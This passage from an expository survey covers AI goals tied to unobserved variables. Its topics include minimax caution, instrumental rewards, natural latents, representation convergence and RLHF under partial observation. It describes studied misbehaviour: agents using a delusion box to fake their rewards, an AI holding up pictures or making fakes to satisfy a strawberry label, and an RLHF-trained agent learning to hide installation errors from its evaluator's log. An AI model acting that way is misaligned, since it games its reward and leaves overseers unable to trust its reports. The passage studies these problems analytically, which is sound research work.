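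These results show that the algorithm finds the policy it is meant to find. They are weaker evidence that the policy is good, because the hidden penalty in that grid world was exactly as bad as the algorithm assumed. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier algorithm would eventually have found the cautious policy if it had started with pessimistic guesses.

### What caution costs

In the earlier choice between left, up and right, the rewards were 1 for the chest, 0.1 for the gold and −10 for the snake. If the chest is on the left, the cautious agent loses 0.9 each time it chooses the gold. If it had good reason to think that the chest was there with probability 99%, going left would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average, almost nine times as much as the gold. Going left has the higher expected reward whenever this probability is above about 92%, but the minimax-optimal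 policy does not depend on this probability.

The argument for ignoring the prior is that no observation will ever correct it. An agent that wrongly believed in the chest would keep going left even though it ran into the snake every time. Ignoring the prior limits this damage, but it also discards useful information if the prior is good. Which matters more depends on where the prior came from. For example, the rewards an agent has seen in hundreds of similar worlds would be much better evidence than its designer's guess.

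Caution also depends on the worst reward the designer considers possible. If the worst that can happen on the left is a loss of 0.1, going up is still minimax-optimal, since 0.1 is better than −0.1. But going up could leave the agent 0.9 worse off than going left, while going left could leave it only 0.2 worse off than taking the gold. An agent that minimized its largest possible regret would go left. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that these two kinds of caution can also lead to different choices when an agent learns from a fixed set of data.

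The same work explains why caution often loses little reward when rewards are visible. An agent that ranks actions by a low estimate of their value loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. That underestimate shrinks with more data on the action. If the reward is permanently hidden, the underestimate never shrinks, so the agent may lose the full amount in every round.

If all rewards are hidden, every action has the same worst case, so a cautious agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, even when the choice is between washing the dishes and breaking them.

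### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

People rarely assume the worst about everything they can't check. A gardener who has watered plants in one garden expects plants in another to need water too. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network to make this kind of guess. In their simulated room, the agent could see its rewards only in the left half. The network predicted rewards for the right half too, and the agent watered the plants correctly in both halves.

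This problem is formally unsolvable because the agent cannot distinguish a world where plants on the right need water from one where they don't. The network succeeded because it treated plants alike wherever they stood, which happened to be correct in this room. In a second experiment, cacti stood only in the right half, and watering them carried a penalty that the agent never saw. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although they looked different in its input.

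The researchers then tried a more moderate form of caution. They trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards, each with different random starting values. The agent improved its policy by repeatedly drawing ten of these networks and using only the most pessimistic one. The networks made similar predictions for familiar plants, and the agent watered those plants 16% more often in the unmonitored half than an agent without this caution did. Their predictions differed for one unfamiliar kind of plant, which the agent watered about 80% less often.

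The agent gives up less reward this way than by assuming the worst about every hidden reward, because it stays confident about familiar things. But if the unfamiliar plants need water, the cautious agent lets them dry out. The method also relies on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. Networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistake, just as the three hearing tests tended to be wrong about the same people, and then even the most pessimistic network would be wrong.

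### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy instead restricts what a goal can be about. Kosoy starts with the earlier example of two states that look the same but have different payoffs, here 1 and 0. Each of the agent's two actions leads to one of these states, and the agent can never find out which.

An agent that considers both possibilities equally likely expects 0.5 per round whatever it does. If the starting state is worth 0.5 and each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, its expected total is 50. An agent that knew the truth would get 99.5. This is the spam filter problem without the option to ask, in a world with states. Nothing in it is irreversible, so the agent does worse only because it lacks information.

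Kosoy argues that the problem comes from attaching payoffs to states that are "just abstract labels in a model", and proposes attaching them to *instrumental states* instead. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from now on, under every policy it might follow. If two situations give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same payoff.

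An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a payoff to each instrumental state and has to meet two conditions. One is continuity, which here means that differences the agent could detect only in the very distant future have very little effect on the payoff. The other is that mixtures have average payoffs:

R(*p* × *μ* + (1 − *p*) × *ν*) = *p* × R(*μ*) + (1 − *p*) × R(*ν*)

Suppose there are three boxes, each with a lever that works only once. When the lever is pulled, the first box always beeps, the second always stays silent, and the third tosses a coin to decide whether to beep. An agent facing the third box is in the same instrumental state as one that has received the first or second box at random, so the payoff for the third box must be the average of the payoffs for the other two. An instrumental reward function therefore cannot express a preference about whether the result was settled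 before the pull.

These conditions lead to a theorem about experiments. For every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that the agent can carry out, and a way of scoring the record *h* of its actions and observations, such that:

R(*μ*) = average of *r*(*h*) when the experiment starts in state *μ*

The experiment is certain to end, and its score *r*(*h*) lies between −2 and 2. One run may give a misleading score, but the average over many runs would be exactly right. Conversely, every experiment that is certain to end and has a bounded score defines a continuous reward function that obeys the mixture rule. The agent can therefore have a goal about the world without seeing its payoff, as long as it could have estimated that payoff by acting differently.

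The estimate is for the state in which the experiment began, and the experiment may destroy that state, so the agent has to apply what it learned to later situations of the same kind. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but does not know at first which metal is heavier. After weighing some balls, it can sort the rest by colour.

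For this setting, where the agent sees which state it is in but has to learn what the state is worth, Kosoy proves a limit on regret. As *γ* approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future, its average regret per round is at most a constant times:

∛[(*τ* + *t*) × *D* × (1 − *γ*) × ln(1/(1 − *γ*))]

Here *t* is the longest average time an experiment takes, and *D* measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. *τ* measures how much the agent's long-run prospects can depend on its current state. *τ* must be finite, which rules out mistakes the agent can never recover from.

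An agent with this *γ* looks ahead about *n* = 1/(1 − *γ*) rounds. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound on its total regret over that period grows as *n*^(2/3), the same rate as for hard games in partial monitoring. When the agent perceives its rewards, the bound grows as √*n*. In both theories, the *n*^(2/3) rate reflects the fact that the agent has to take time away from its goal to find out how well it is doing.

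### Should goals be limited to what an experiment could test?

The case for Kosoy's restriction is that a goal without it may be impossible to learn, even with unlimited time and no irreversible mistakes, so whoever gives an agent such a goal can't expect experience to improve its performance. The restriction also makes a goal independent of any particular world model, because the goal refers only to what the agent would observe if it acted in various ways. The agent could therefore keep the same goal after replacing its model with a better one.

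*The Pointers Problem* counters that people care about things they never observe. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. The person would probably rank the two worlds about equally, despite preferring the one without the genocide.

This example conflicts with Kosoy's restriction less than it seems to, because the restriction allows goals about anything that some experiment could detect, even if nobody ever runs it. A genocide leaves survivors, graves and missing people, so an agent able to investigate could find evidence of it. The restriction rules out a goal about the genocide only for an agent whose actions and sensors could never reveal it.

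Facts about the past are a harder case. Someone may care whether a grandparent was in pain when they died, even if no trace of the answer remains. An instrumental state describes only future observations, so two pasts that leave the same traces count as the same state. Kosoy considers a looser version in which the payoff can also depend on what the agent has already done and observed. This would help only a grandchild who was in the room. It is also too permissive, because any behaviour is optimal for some payoff of this kind. For instance, an agent that walks in circles would be behaving optimally if its payoff were 1 for having walked in circles so far.

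Kosoy also raises a problem about outcomes after the agent's destruction. A bodyguard robot may be able to save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. The theory assumes that observations continue forever, so one way to represent destruction is as a special observation that repeats endlessly. But then every future after the robot's destruction is the same instrumental state and must have the same payoff. The robot therefore could not prefer saving the person to failing if it would be destroyed either way, even though bystanders could easily tell the difference.

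The essay considers several solutions. The robot could model itself as a ghost that keeps watching through its camera but can't act, which Kosoy calls "a very fragile construct". It could have different payoffs for futures it cannot tell apart, but then it would no longer be guaranteed to be able to learn. Kosoy prefers to add a human adviser whom the robot consults before taking irreversible steps. The robot would then sacrifice itself when the adviser's beliefs and advice supported doing so. Kosoy thinks a limit on regret is plausible here but leaves the proof to future work. Even with such a proof, the robot would depend on the adviser's judgement of what happens after the robot is destroyed, which it could not correct through its own experiments.

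The bodyguard example suggests treating the restriction as a condition for learning rather than a rule about what goals can be. A robot that wants the person to survive has a clear goal, and it may have good evidence that blocking the bullet will achieve it. It can learn how bullets and bodies behave from cases it observes, but it cannot check whether those lessons hold in the one case where it will not be there to see the result.

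## Goals defined over the state of the world

An agent whose goal concerns its own observations can reach that goal by altering the observations. To study when an agent would do this, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives an idealized learner a *delusion box* that sits between it and the world. In each round the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program *d* for the box to run. If the world sends the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that displays a perfect score or a picture of a finished task.

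### Which agents use a delusion box

Suppose an agent wants high rewards, and the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. Let *P* be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Setting the box to display 1 is worth at least *P* per round. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give perfect rewards. Using the box is therefore better whenever

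*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent whose goal is to receive a particular pattern of observations. It also holds for an agent that wants to predict its next observation correctly, because it can make the box display the same thing forever. The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about the world. It gains no knowledge from a display it programmed itself, so it does not keep using the box. They argue for these claims but do not fully prove them.

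The reward-seeking agent knows that it is overwriting its reward, and it can do so while still receiving accurate information about everything else. That information is useful because anyone who changed the agent's program could end its perfect rewards. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, this agent's best policy is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its own program intact.

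### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard proposed his method of evaluating hidden states as an answer to the delusion box. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h*, meaning the one that maximizes P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*). The prior ρ(*q*) halves with every extra bit in the model's description, which favors shorter models. The agent then uses the formula given earlier to average utility over the model's possible sequences of hidden states, weighted by their probabilities.

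His main example is a world with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which change at every step:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true a step earlier, and false otherwise, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value.
- *r* takes the value that *s* had a step earlier.
- *v* takes the value that *r* had a step earlier.

The agent sees *s* and *v*, unless it uses a delusion box to replace both readings with values of its choice. It gets utility 1 when it sets an action variable *a* equal to the environment variable it does not observe, and 0 otherwise.

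Nobody tells the agent about *r*. But as long as no random flip occurs, the pair (*s*, *v*), written with 1 for true and 0 for false, usually cycles through the seven readings 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01 and 01. The reading 10 sometimes comes before 00 and sometimes before 11, so something unseen must help determine the next reading. Hibbard argues that after enough training the agent will very probably learn the true rules, because no shorter set of rules fits the data. The phrase "the variable that is not observed" then matches *r* in the agent's model.

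The agent's expected utility is the probability that *r* is true if it chooses *a* = true, and the probability that *r* is false if it chooses *a* = false. The agent therefore does best by estimating *r* as accurately as possible.

This is why the agent leaves its sensors alone. While they work, it always knows *r*. If it switches on the box, it has to guess *r* from the rules and misses any random flips. Its first guess is certain to be right, its next two are right 99% of the time, and its fourth 98%. In the long run its accuracy falls to 50%. Displaying invented readings does not help, because the agent's model includes the box, so it knows those readings carry no information about *r*.

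Hibbard points out that the random flips matter because, in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model could forecast everything and would lose nothing by covering its sensors. He also says that he demonstrates the idea by example and has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

A more important limitation of the example is that the "unobserved" variable *r* always equals the *s* that the agent saw one step earlier, so the agent has in effect already observed it. The example therefore does not show what happens when a goal depends on a variable that the observations cannot identify.

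A small change to the world can make the agent fail. Suppose that *r* stores the opposite of the previous *s*, and that the other two rules also contain a "not", so that every observation keeps the same probability. The agent will still learn Hibbard's original rules because they are shorter. It will then choose the wrong value at every step, calculating an expected utility of 1 but getting 0. No observation will ever reveal the error. The agent also has no reason to use the delusion box, so an agent can fail completely at its goal even when nothing distorts its observations.

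Hibbard accepts that his method needs prior assumptions about the world. The designer has to write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned the model in which it must identify John Smith and his health. The description may match nothing in the model, or match several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

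### The strawberry on the pedestal

Designers could also use examples instead of a description. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes showing an AI objects through a webcam while a teacher labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean that a strawberry caused the image, but the labels are equally consistent with "strawberry" meaning certain patterns of pixels. An AI that learned the second concept could achieve its goal by holding a picture in front of the webcam.

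*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers a longer list of candidates. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. A chain of causes leads from a strawberry farm to the fruit, to its place on the pedestal, to the second person's judgement and to the button. The AI could attach its goal to any link in this chain.

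The later links fit the labels better. If the second person accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the hypothesis "a positive example is whatever gets the button pressed" explains the resulting label, but no fact about strawberries does. The same is true whenever a realistic fake strawberry fools her.

A few mistakes in the labels can make a large difference. Suppose the AI sees 1,000 labels, ten of which are wrong because of convincing fakes. The hypothesis "strawberry, with a 1% error rate" gives these labels a probability about 2 × 10²⁴ times smaller than a hypothesis that predicts the teacher's mistakes perfectly. A prior like Hibbard's would still favor the intended concept overall only if its description were at least 81 bits shorter. If the teacher made no mistakes, the two hypotheses would fit equally well, and the prior would favor the simpler one.

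Experiments can make this problem worse. An AI that was unsure what its labels meant could press the button itself while the pedestal was empty. The positive label it received would support the hypothesis that only the button matters. The experiment correctly shows what causes the labels, but the designers wanted the AI to learn what the labels were meant to indicate.

Yudkowsky considers several remedies. The AI could stay very close to past examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the rival concepts to people and ask which one they meant, without running the misleading experiment. Or the learning method could look for a simple, direct relation between the object and the label and exclude any model of the person who presses the button. But a clever enough learner might get around that rule by finding a very complicated property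 of the fruit that amounted to "would fool this person". Yudkowsky thinks machine-learning researchers may still solve the problem.

### When the goal's variable drops out of the model

A goal that refers to the right variable can stop doing so when the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model.

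His proposal is to translate the goal. He looks for a function φ that gives, for each state *y* in the new model, a probability for each state *x* in the old one. The new state's utility is then an average of the old utilities:

U_new(*y*) = Σ φ(*x* | *y*) × U_old(*x*), summed over *x*

He chooses φ, and a second function that translates in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the result should be nearly the same as predicting directly with the new model. The models' predictions about observations should also match.

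De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation his program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

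The answer is less clear for a goal about an inner position. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. Neither model shows whether the designer would agree with those values. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones.

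John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* considers an AI that is supposed to help a person whose goals refer to variables in their own mental model of the world. Some of those variables may match nothing in the world. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, though there are no ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts the person's model, but if it uses its own, better model, the quantity the person cares about may not exist in it.

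Watching what people do would not fully answer the question. As the essay points out, people's choices depend on their estimates of hidden variables, not on the true values. Choices also provide no evidence of how much someone cares about things they cannot affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never influence. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions is difficult too, because the actions may not fit their model of the world. Premodern people, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

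### Does experience correct a wrongly attached goal?

Imagine an AI has made two mistakes. It believes wax strawberries go mouldy within a week, and its goal is to produce things that its teacher takes for strawberries. The first mistake leads to a false prediction, so when the wax is still shiny after a week, the AI updates its beliefs. But if the AI makes a wax strawberry and the teacher presses the button, it has achieved its goal as planned. Even if it later discovers that the teacher meant real fruit, it will treat this as a fact about the teacher and have no reason to change its goal.

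The argument is that almost any experience can improve an AI's ability to predict and plan, because mistakes in either tend to make its plans fail, whatever its goal. The goal itself improves only if someone provides information about the intended goal and the AI learns from it in the right way. A more capable AI could therefore correct its errors about physics while keeping a small error about its intended goal.

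The distinction in this argument is slightly misplaced, because beliefs about hidden variables can also stay wrong forever, as with the two physicians who agreed on every future test result. An AI with exactly the right goal could still fail if it misestimated a variable that its observations did not identify. It is better to distinguish errors that eventually lead to a surprising observation from errors that never do. Wrongly attached goals usually belong to the second group, as do many false beliefs.

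Another objection is that developers correct goals during training. If the AI puts a photograph in front of the webcam and the teacher notices, she can give it a bad rating, and training will make that behaviour less likely. This does correct the AI, but only while the teacher can tell the difference, and only until training ends. The AI can go on learning about mould and wax after that.

Perhaps designers could have the AI learn the goal itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that does not know its true utility function over states of the world. The agent never sees the inner reward that the world produces, only an observed reward that it may have tampered with. An agent that understood this could treat a reward as evidence about its true utility, and it would know that a reward from a rigged sensor is not evidence. Learning that the teacher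 wanted real fruit would then change the AI's plans.

The reply is that designers still have to give the AI one goal correctly, which is to do what people meant. "Do what people would say they meant" is a similar goal, but an AI could satisfy it by changing what people say. Still, an approximate version of the goal may be more useful here than in the strawberry case. An AI whose goal is roughly to do what people meant has some reason to ask them about unclear cases, while an AI whose goal is to produce convincing fakes has none. The disagreement is largely about whether asking would bring the AI's goal closer to the intended one or only help the AI pursue the goal it already has.

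The objection that has led to the most research is that the AI may have the right concept before anyone teaches it the goal. An AI that learns from a wide range of data can use the concept of a strawberry to predict taste, price, mould and seeds. The teacher's labels then only have to pick out that concept from the others the AI has. A trained network also does not necessarily learn the hypothesis that best fits its labels, so it may learn "strawberry" and treat the banana-peel incident as noise. How well this works depends on whether AIs learn the same concepts as people.

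### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The *natural abstraction* claim is that very different learners in the same environment will tend to learn the same hidden variables, because some patterns are useful to anyone who makes predictions. *The Pointers Problem* uses trees as an example. Examining one tree probably gives information about other trees, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this. If the claim is true, people can refer to a tree, or a strawberry, and expect an AI to have a matching variable.

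Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can guarantee such a match. Alice and Bob each have a model of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two distant parts of a gas. Alice's model contains a hidden variable Λ, and Bob's may contain a completely different one. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. *Agreement*: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to all possible values of X₁ and X₂.
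2. *Mediation*: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the hidden variable is known. This is the same assumption as conditional independence in medical tests.
3. *Redundancy*: Alice can work out her variable from either set of observations alone, so Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. By the theorem, when agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is also redundant.

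The proof starts from the fact that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's variable is known, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's variable has only one possible value. The other direction follows because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. If Alice's guarantee has to cover those choices, she must be able to calculate her variable from either one.

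Real cases rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing any variable that makes the two batches independent leaves at most about twice that uncertainty about the majority, or 0.12 bits.

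Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals some quantity calculated from X₂, and this shared quantity accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Some familiar hidden variables differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Observations | Hidden variable | Explains the connection? | Readable from either set alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
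| Two distant parts of a gas | Temperature | Yes | Almost exactly |
| Two batches of 500 rolls of a die | Bias of the die | Yes | Approximately |
| Two medical tests with independent errors | Illness | Yes | No, if each is only 90% accurate |
| Two large batches of antibody tests | Having the antibody | Yes | Almost exactly |
| Two large batches of antibody tests | Illness | No, if some people with the antibody have recovered | No |

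The last two rows show a limit on what the theorem can do for goals. Natural latents are variables that anyone could calculate from either part of the data, so they are close to being observable. If a goal is about illness and the only data are antibody tests, the theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob can both talk about the antibody, but it guarantees nothing about illness. Similarly, two frames of a video may both show that an object looks like a strawberry without showing whether it is one. If the observations also included its smell, its taste and its cells under a microscope, being a strawberry would be much closer to a natural latent.

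Bob may also have a variable that determines Alice's without having her concept. If his hidden variable is the complete state of one part of the gas, it determines the temperature, but he may never have calculated a temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They expect, but have not proved, that learners will often represent these variables separately, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations and the largest one that both sets contain. An agent with limited memory, or one that must not depend on a single input, would therefore have a reason to keep track of it.

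### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think much of the convergence has already happened. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every possible meaning. Researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and developers can sometimes merge separately trained networks.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three possible reasons. Training may favour simple representations. Larger networks can represent more things, so the representations available to them are more likely to overlap. And fewer representations work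 for many tasks than for one. The paper summarises the evidence as showing only that some convergence can sometimes be found in models trained for similar tasks.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing image networks with language networks. With 1,001 captioned photographs, for example, they would list the ten photographs that the image network represents as most similar to a given photograph, and the ten captions that the language network represents as most similar to its caption. The *neighbour overlap* is the share of photograph-caption pairs that appear in both lists, averaged over all the photographs. Unrelated networks would score 10/1,000, or 1%. The real overlap is higher and tends to increase as the networks become more capable.

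Other measures compare all the similarities instead of just the nearest neighbours, and these also seemed to show convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that network size inflates these scores. The more numbers a network uses to represent each item, the more similar it looks to an unrelated network. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so the chances of a lucky match rise from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

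To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs of items at random, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produced. After this correction, the trend in the global measures largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap remained, although the distances between neighbours differed across networks.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixed up whether agreement is local or global with whether it concerns relations or distances. They joined all the items in each network into a tree with the smallest possible total length and checked which links the trees shared. This overlap also generally grew with network size, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the lengths of the links had to match as well, agreement weakened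 and the trend flattened.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested neighbour overlap on larger sets of items, found that it fell sharply, and concluded that the networks share only a coarse structure. In a set of a thousand photographs, a strawberry's nearest neighbours may include other red fruit, but in a set of a million they may all be strawberries on white plates, and two networks can easily disagree about which ten are closest.

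*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares all four studies and attributes the collapse at least partly to this change of scale, since the overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours increased in proportion to the number of items. It also reports that about 88% of the links shared by You and colleagues' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats a local one.

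Gröger and colleagues' correction also has a problem. In one family of language models, it changed the trend in a global measure from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging globally, but there is fairly strong evidence that they increasingly agree about which items are most alike.

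That agreement does not establish that networks have the variable a goal needs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to both strawberries and good fakes, it is unclear whether it represents "strawberry" or "strawberry or good fake". The paper warns that studies of convergence may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation, and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

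Shared data could also produce shared mistakes. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier research attributes convergence partly to similarities in networks' training data. Photographs of wax strawberries look much like photographs of real ones, and people may caption both as "strawberries". Networks trained only on such photographs and captions could match almost perfectly in which pictures they represent as similar, without needing a variable for whether the fruit is real. That variable would be useful to a network that also had to learn what happens when someone cuts the fruit open.

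## Training on feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

A network that can tell a wax strawberry from a real one still has to learn which one people want. It usually learns this from people's judgements, which depend on what they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged it from a video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave it good feedback.

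The robot learned by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers have since used for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People compare two of an AI's responses or actions at a time and choose the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each response a score. They then gradually adjust the AI so that its responses get higher scores.

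### When the evaluator sees everything

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what this procedure learns when evaluators miss part of what happened. Let *s* be a complete run, meaning everything that happens while the AI carries out a task. The run's *return* G(*s*) is how good it is by the evaluator's own standards. If she sees everything, the model assumes that she chooses run *s* over run *s′* with probability

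P(*s* over *s′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*[G(*s*) − G(*s′*)]))

where *β* measures how reliably she picks the better run. With *β* = 1, an evaluator who picks one run 73% of the time must value it about 1 point more than the other.

Each choice probability therefore determines the difference between two returns. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that all the probabilities together determine the returns up to an added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best.

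### Training for how good an outcome looks

Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation O(*s*), such as a log file. She gives each run *s′* that might have produced it a probability B(*s′* | O(*s*)), and judges the log by the average return:

G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) × G(*s′*), summed over all runs *s′*

If developers train the reward model as though she had seen everything, it learns G_obs instead of G. The AI's training then favours the policy π with the highest value of

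J_obs(π) = Σ P(*s* | π) × G_obs(*s*), summed over all runs *s*

The evaluator wants a high J(π), which is the same sum with G in place of G_obs. Hibbard's agent maximized an average over its own beliefs. Here the average is over the evaluator's beliefs, so a policy can score better by changing what she sees.

Lang and colleagues define two errors. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

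- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

Deceptive inflation does not require any intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but the agent gives up more to provide the information than the information is worth. In Lang and colleagues' example, a PhD student meets an adviser for an hour a week. Describing the past week in 15 minutes would leave time to plan the next one. A student who spends the whole hour on past work gives a fuller impression of it but gets no advice.

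They prove that if RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy maximizes J_obs, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly optimal policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error or both.

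The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. The evaluator must choose according to the formula above, with her average estimates in place of the true returns. Real people are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues don't expect this to help. The evaluator's beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, but they must not adjust to the policy being trained. If she knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. The theorem doesn't give the size of the errors.

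### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an AI has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The AI can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, which is all the evaluator sees, and a failure hidden this way loses 6 points.

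Successes always appear in the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the AI either stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. She gives −4 to a log that shows the failure, so hiding the error raises the AI's score by 2 points whenever the CUDA installation fails.

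The table gives each policy's average return in two settings. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time and she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| Policy | Actual, first setting | As it looks | Actual, second setting | As it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
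| Install drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, RLHF teaches the AI to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The AI would have learned the honest policy if the evaluator had put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. In the second setting, the evaluator's suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification. The best policy there is to stop after installing the drivers, since CUDA will probably fail to install, but stopping leaves a log that shows nothing about CUDA, which the evaluator distrusts. The AI therefore learns to attempt the CUDA installation openly, even though it usually fails, to show that it isn't hiding an error.

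In the second setting, the problem remains however suspicious the evaluators are. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to them than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the chance of success is above zero and below one third.

### When developers know the evaluator's beliefs

Part of the trouble is that the developers treat a judgement of a log as a judgement of what happened. Suppose they know the evaluator's probabilities B exactly and take them into account. Lang and colleagues proved that her choices are then compatible with the true returns G and with every alternative of the form

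G + G′ + *c*

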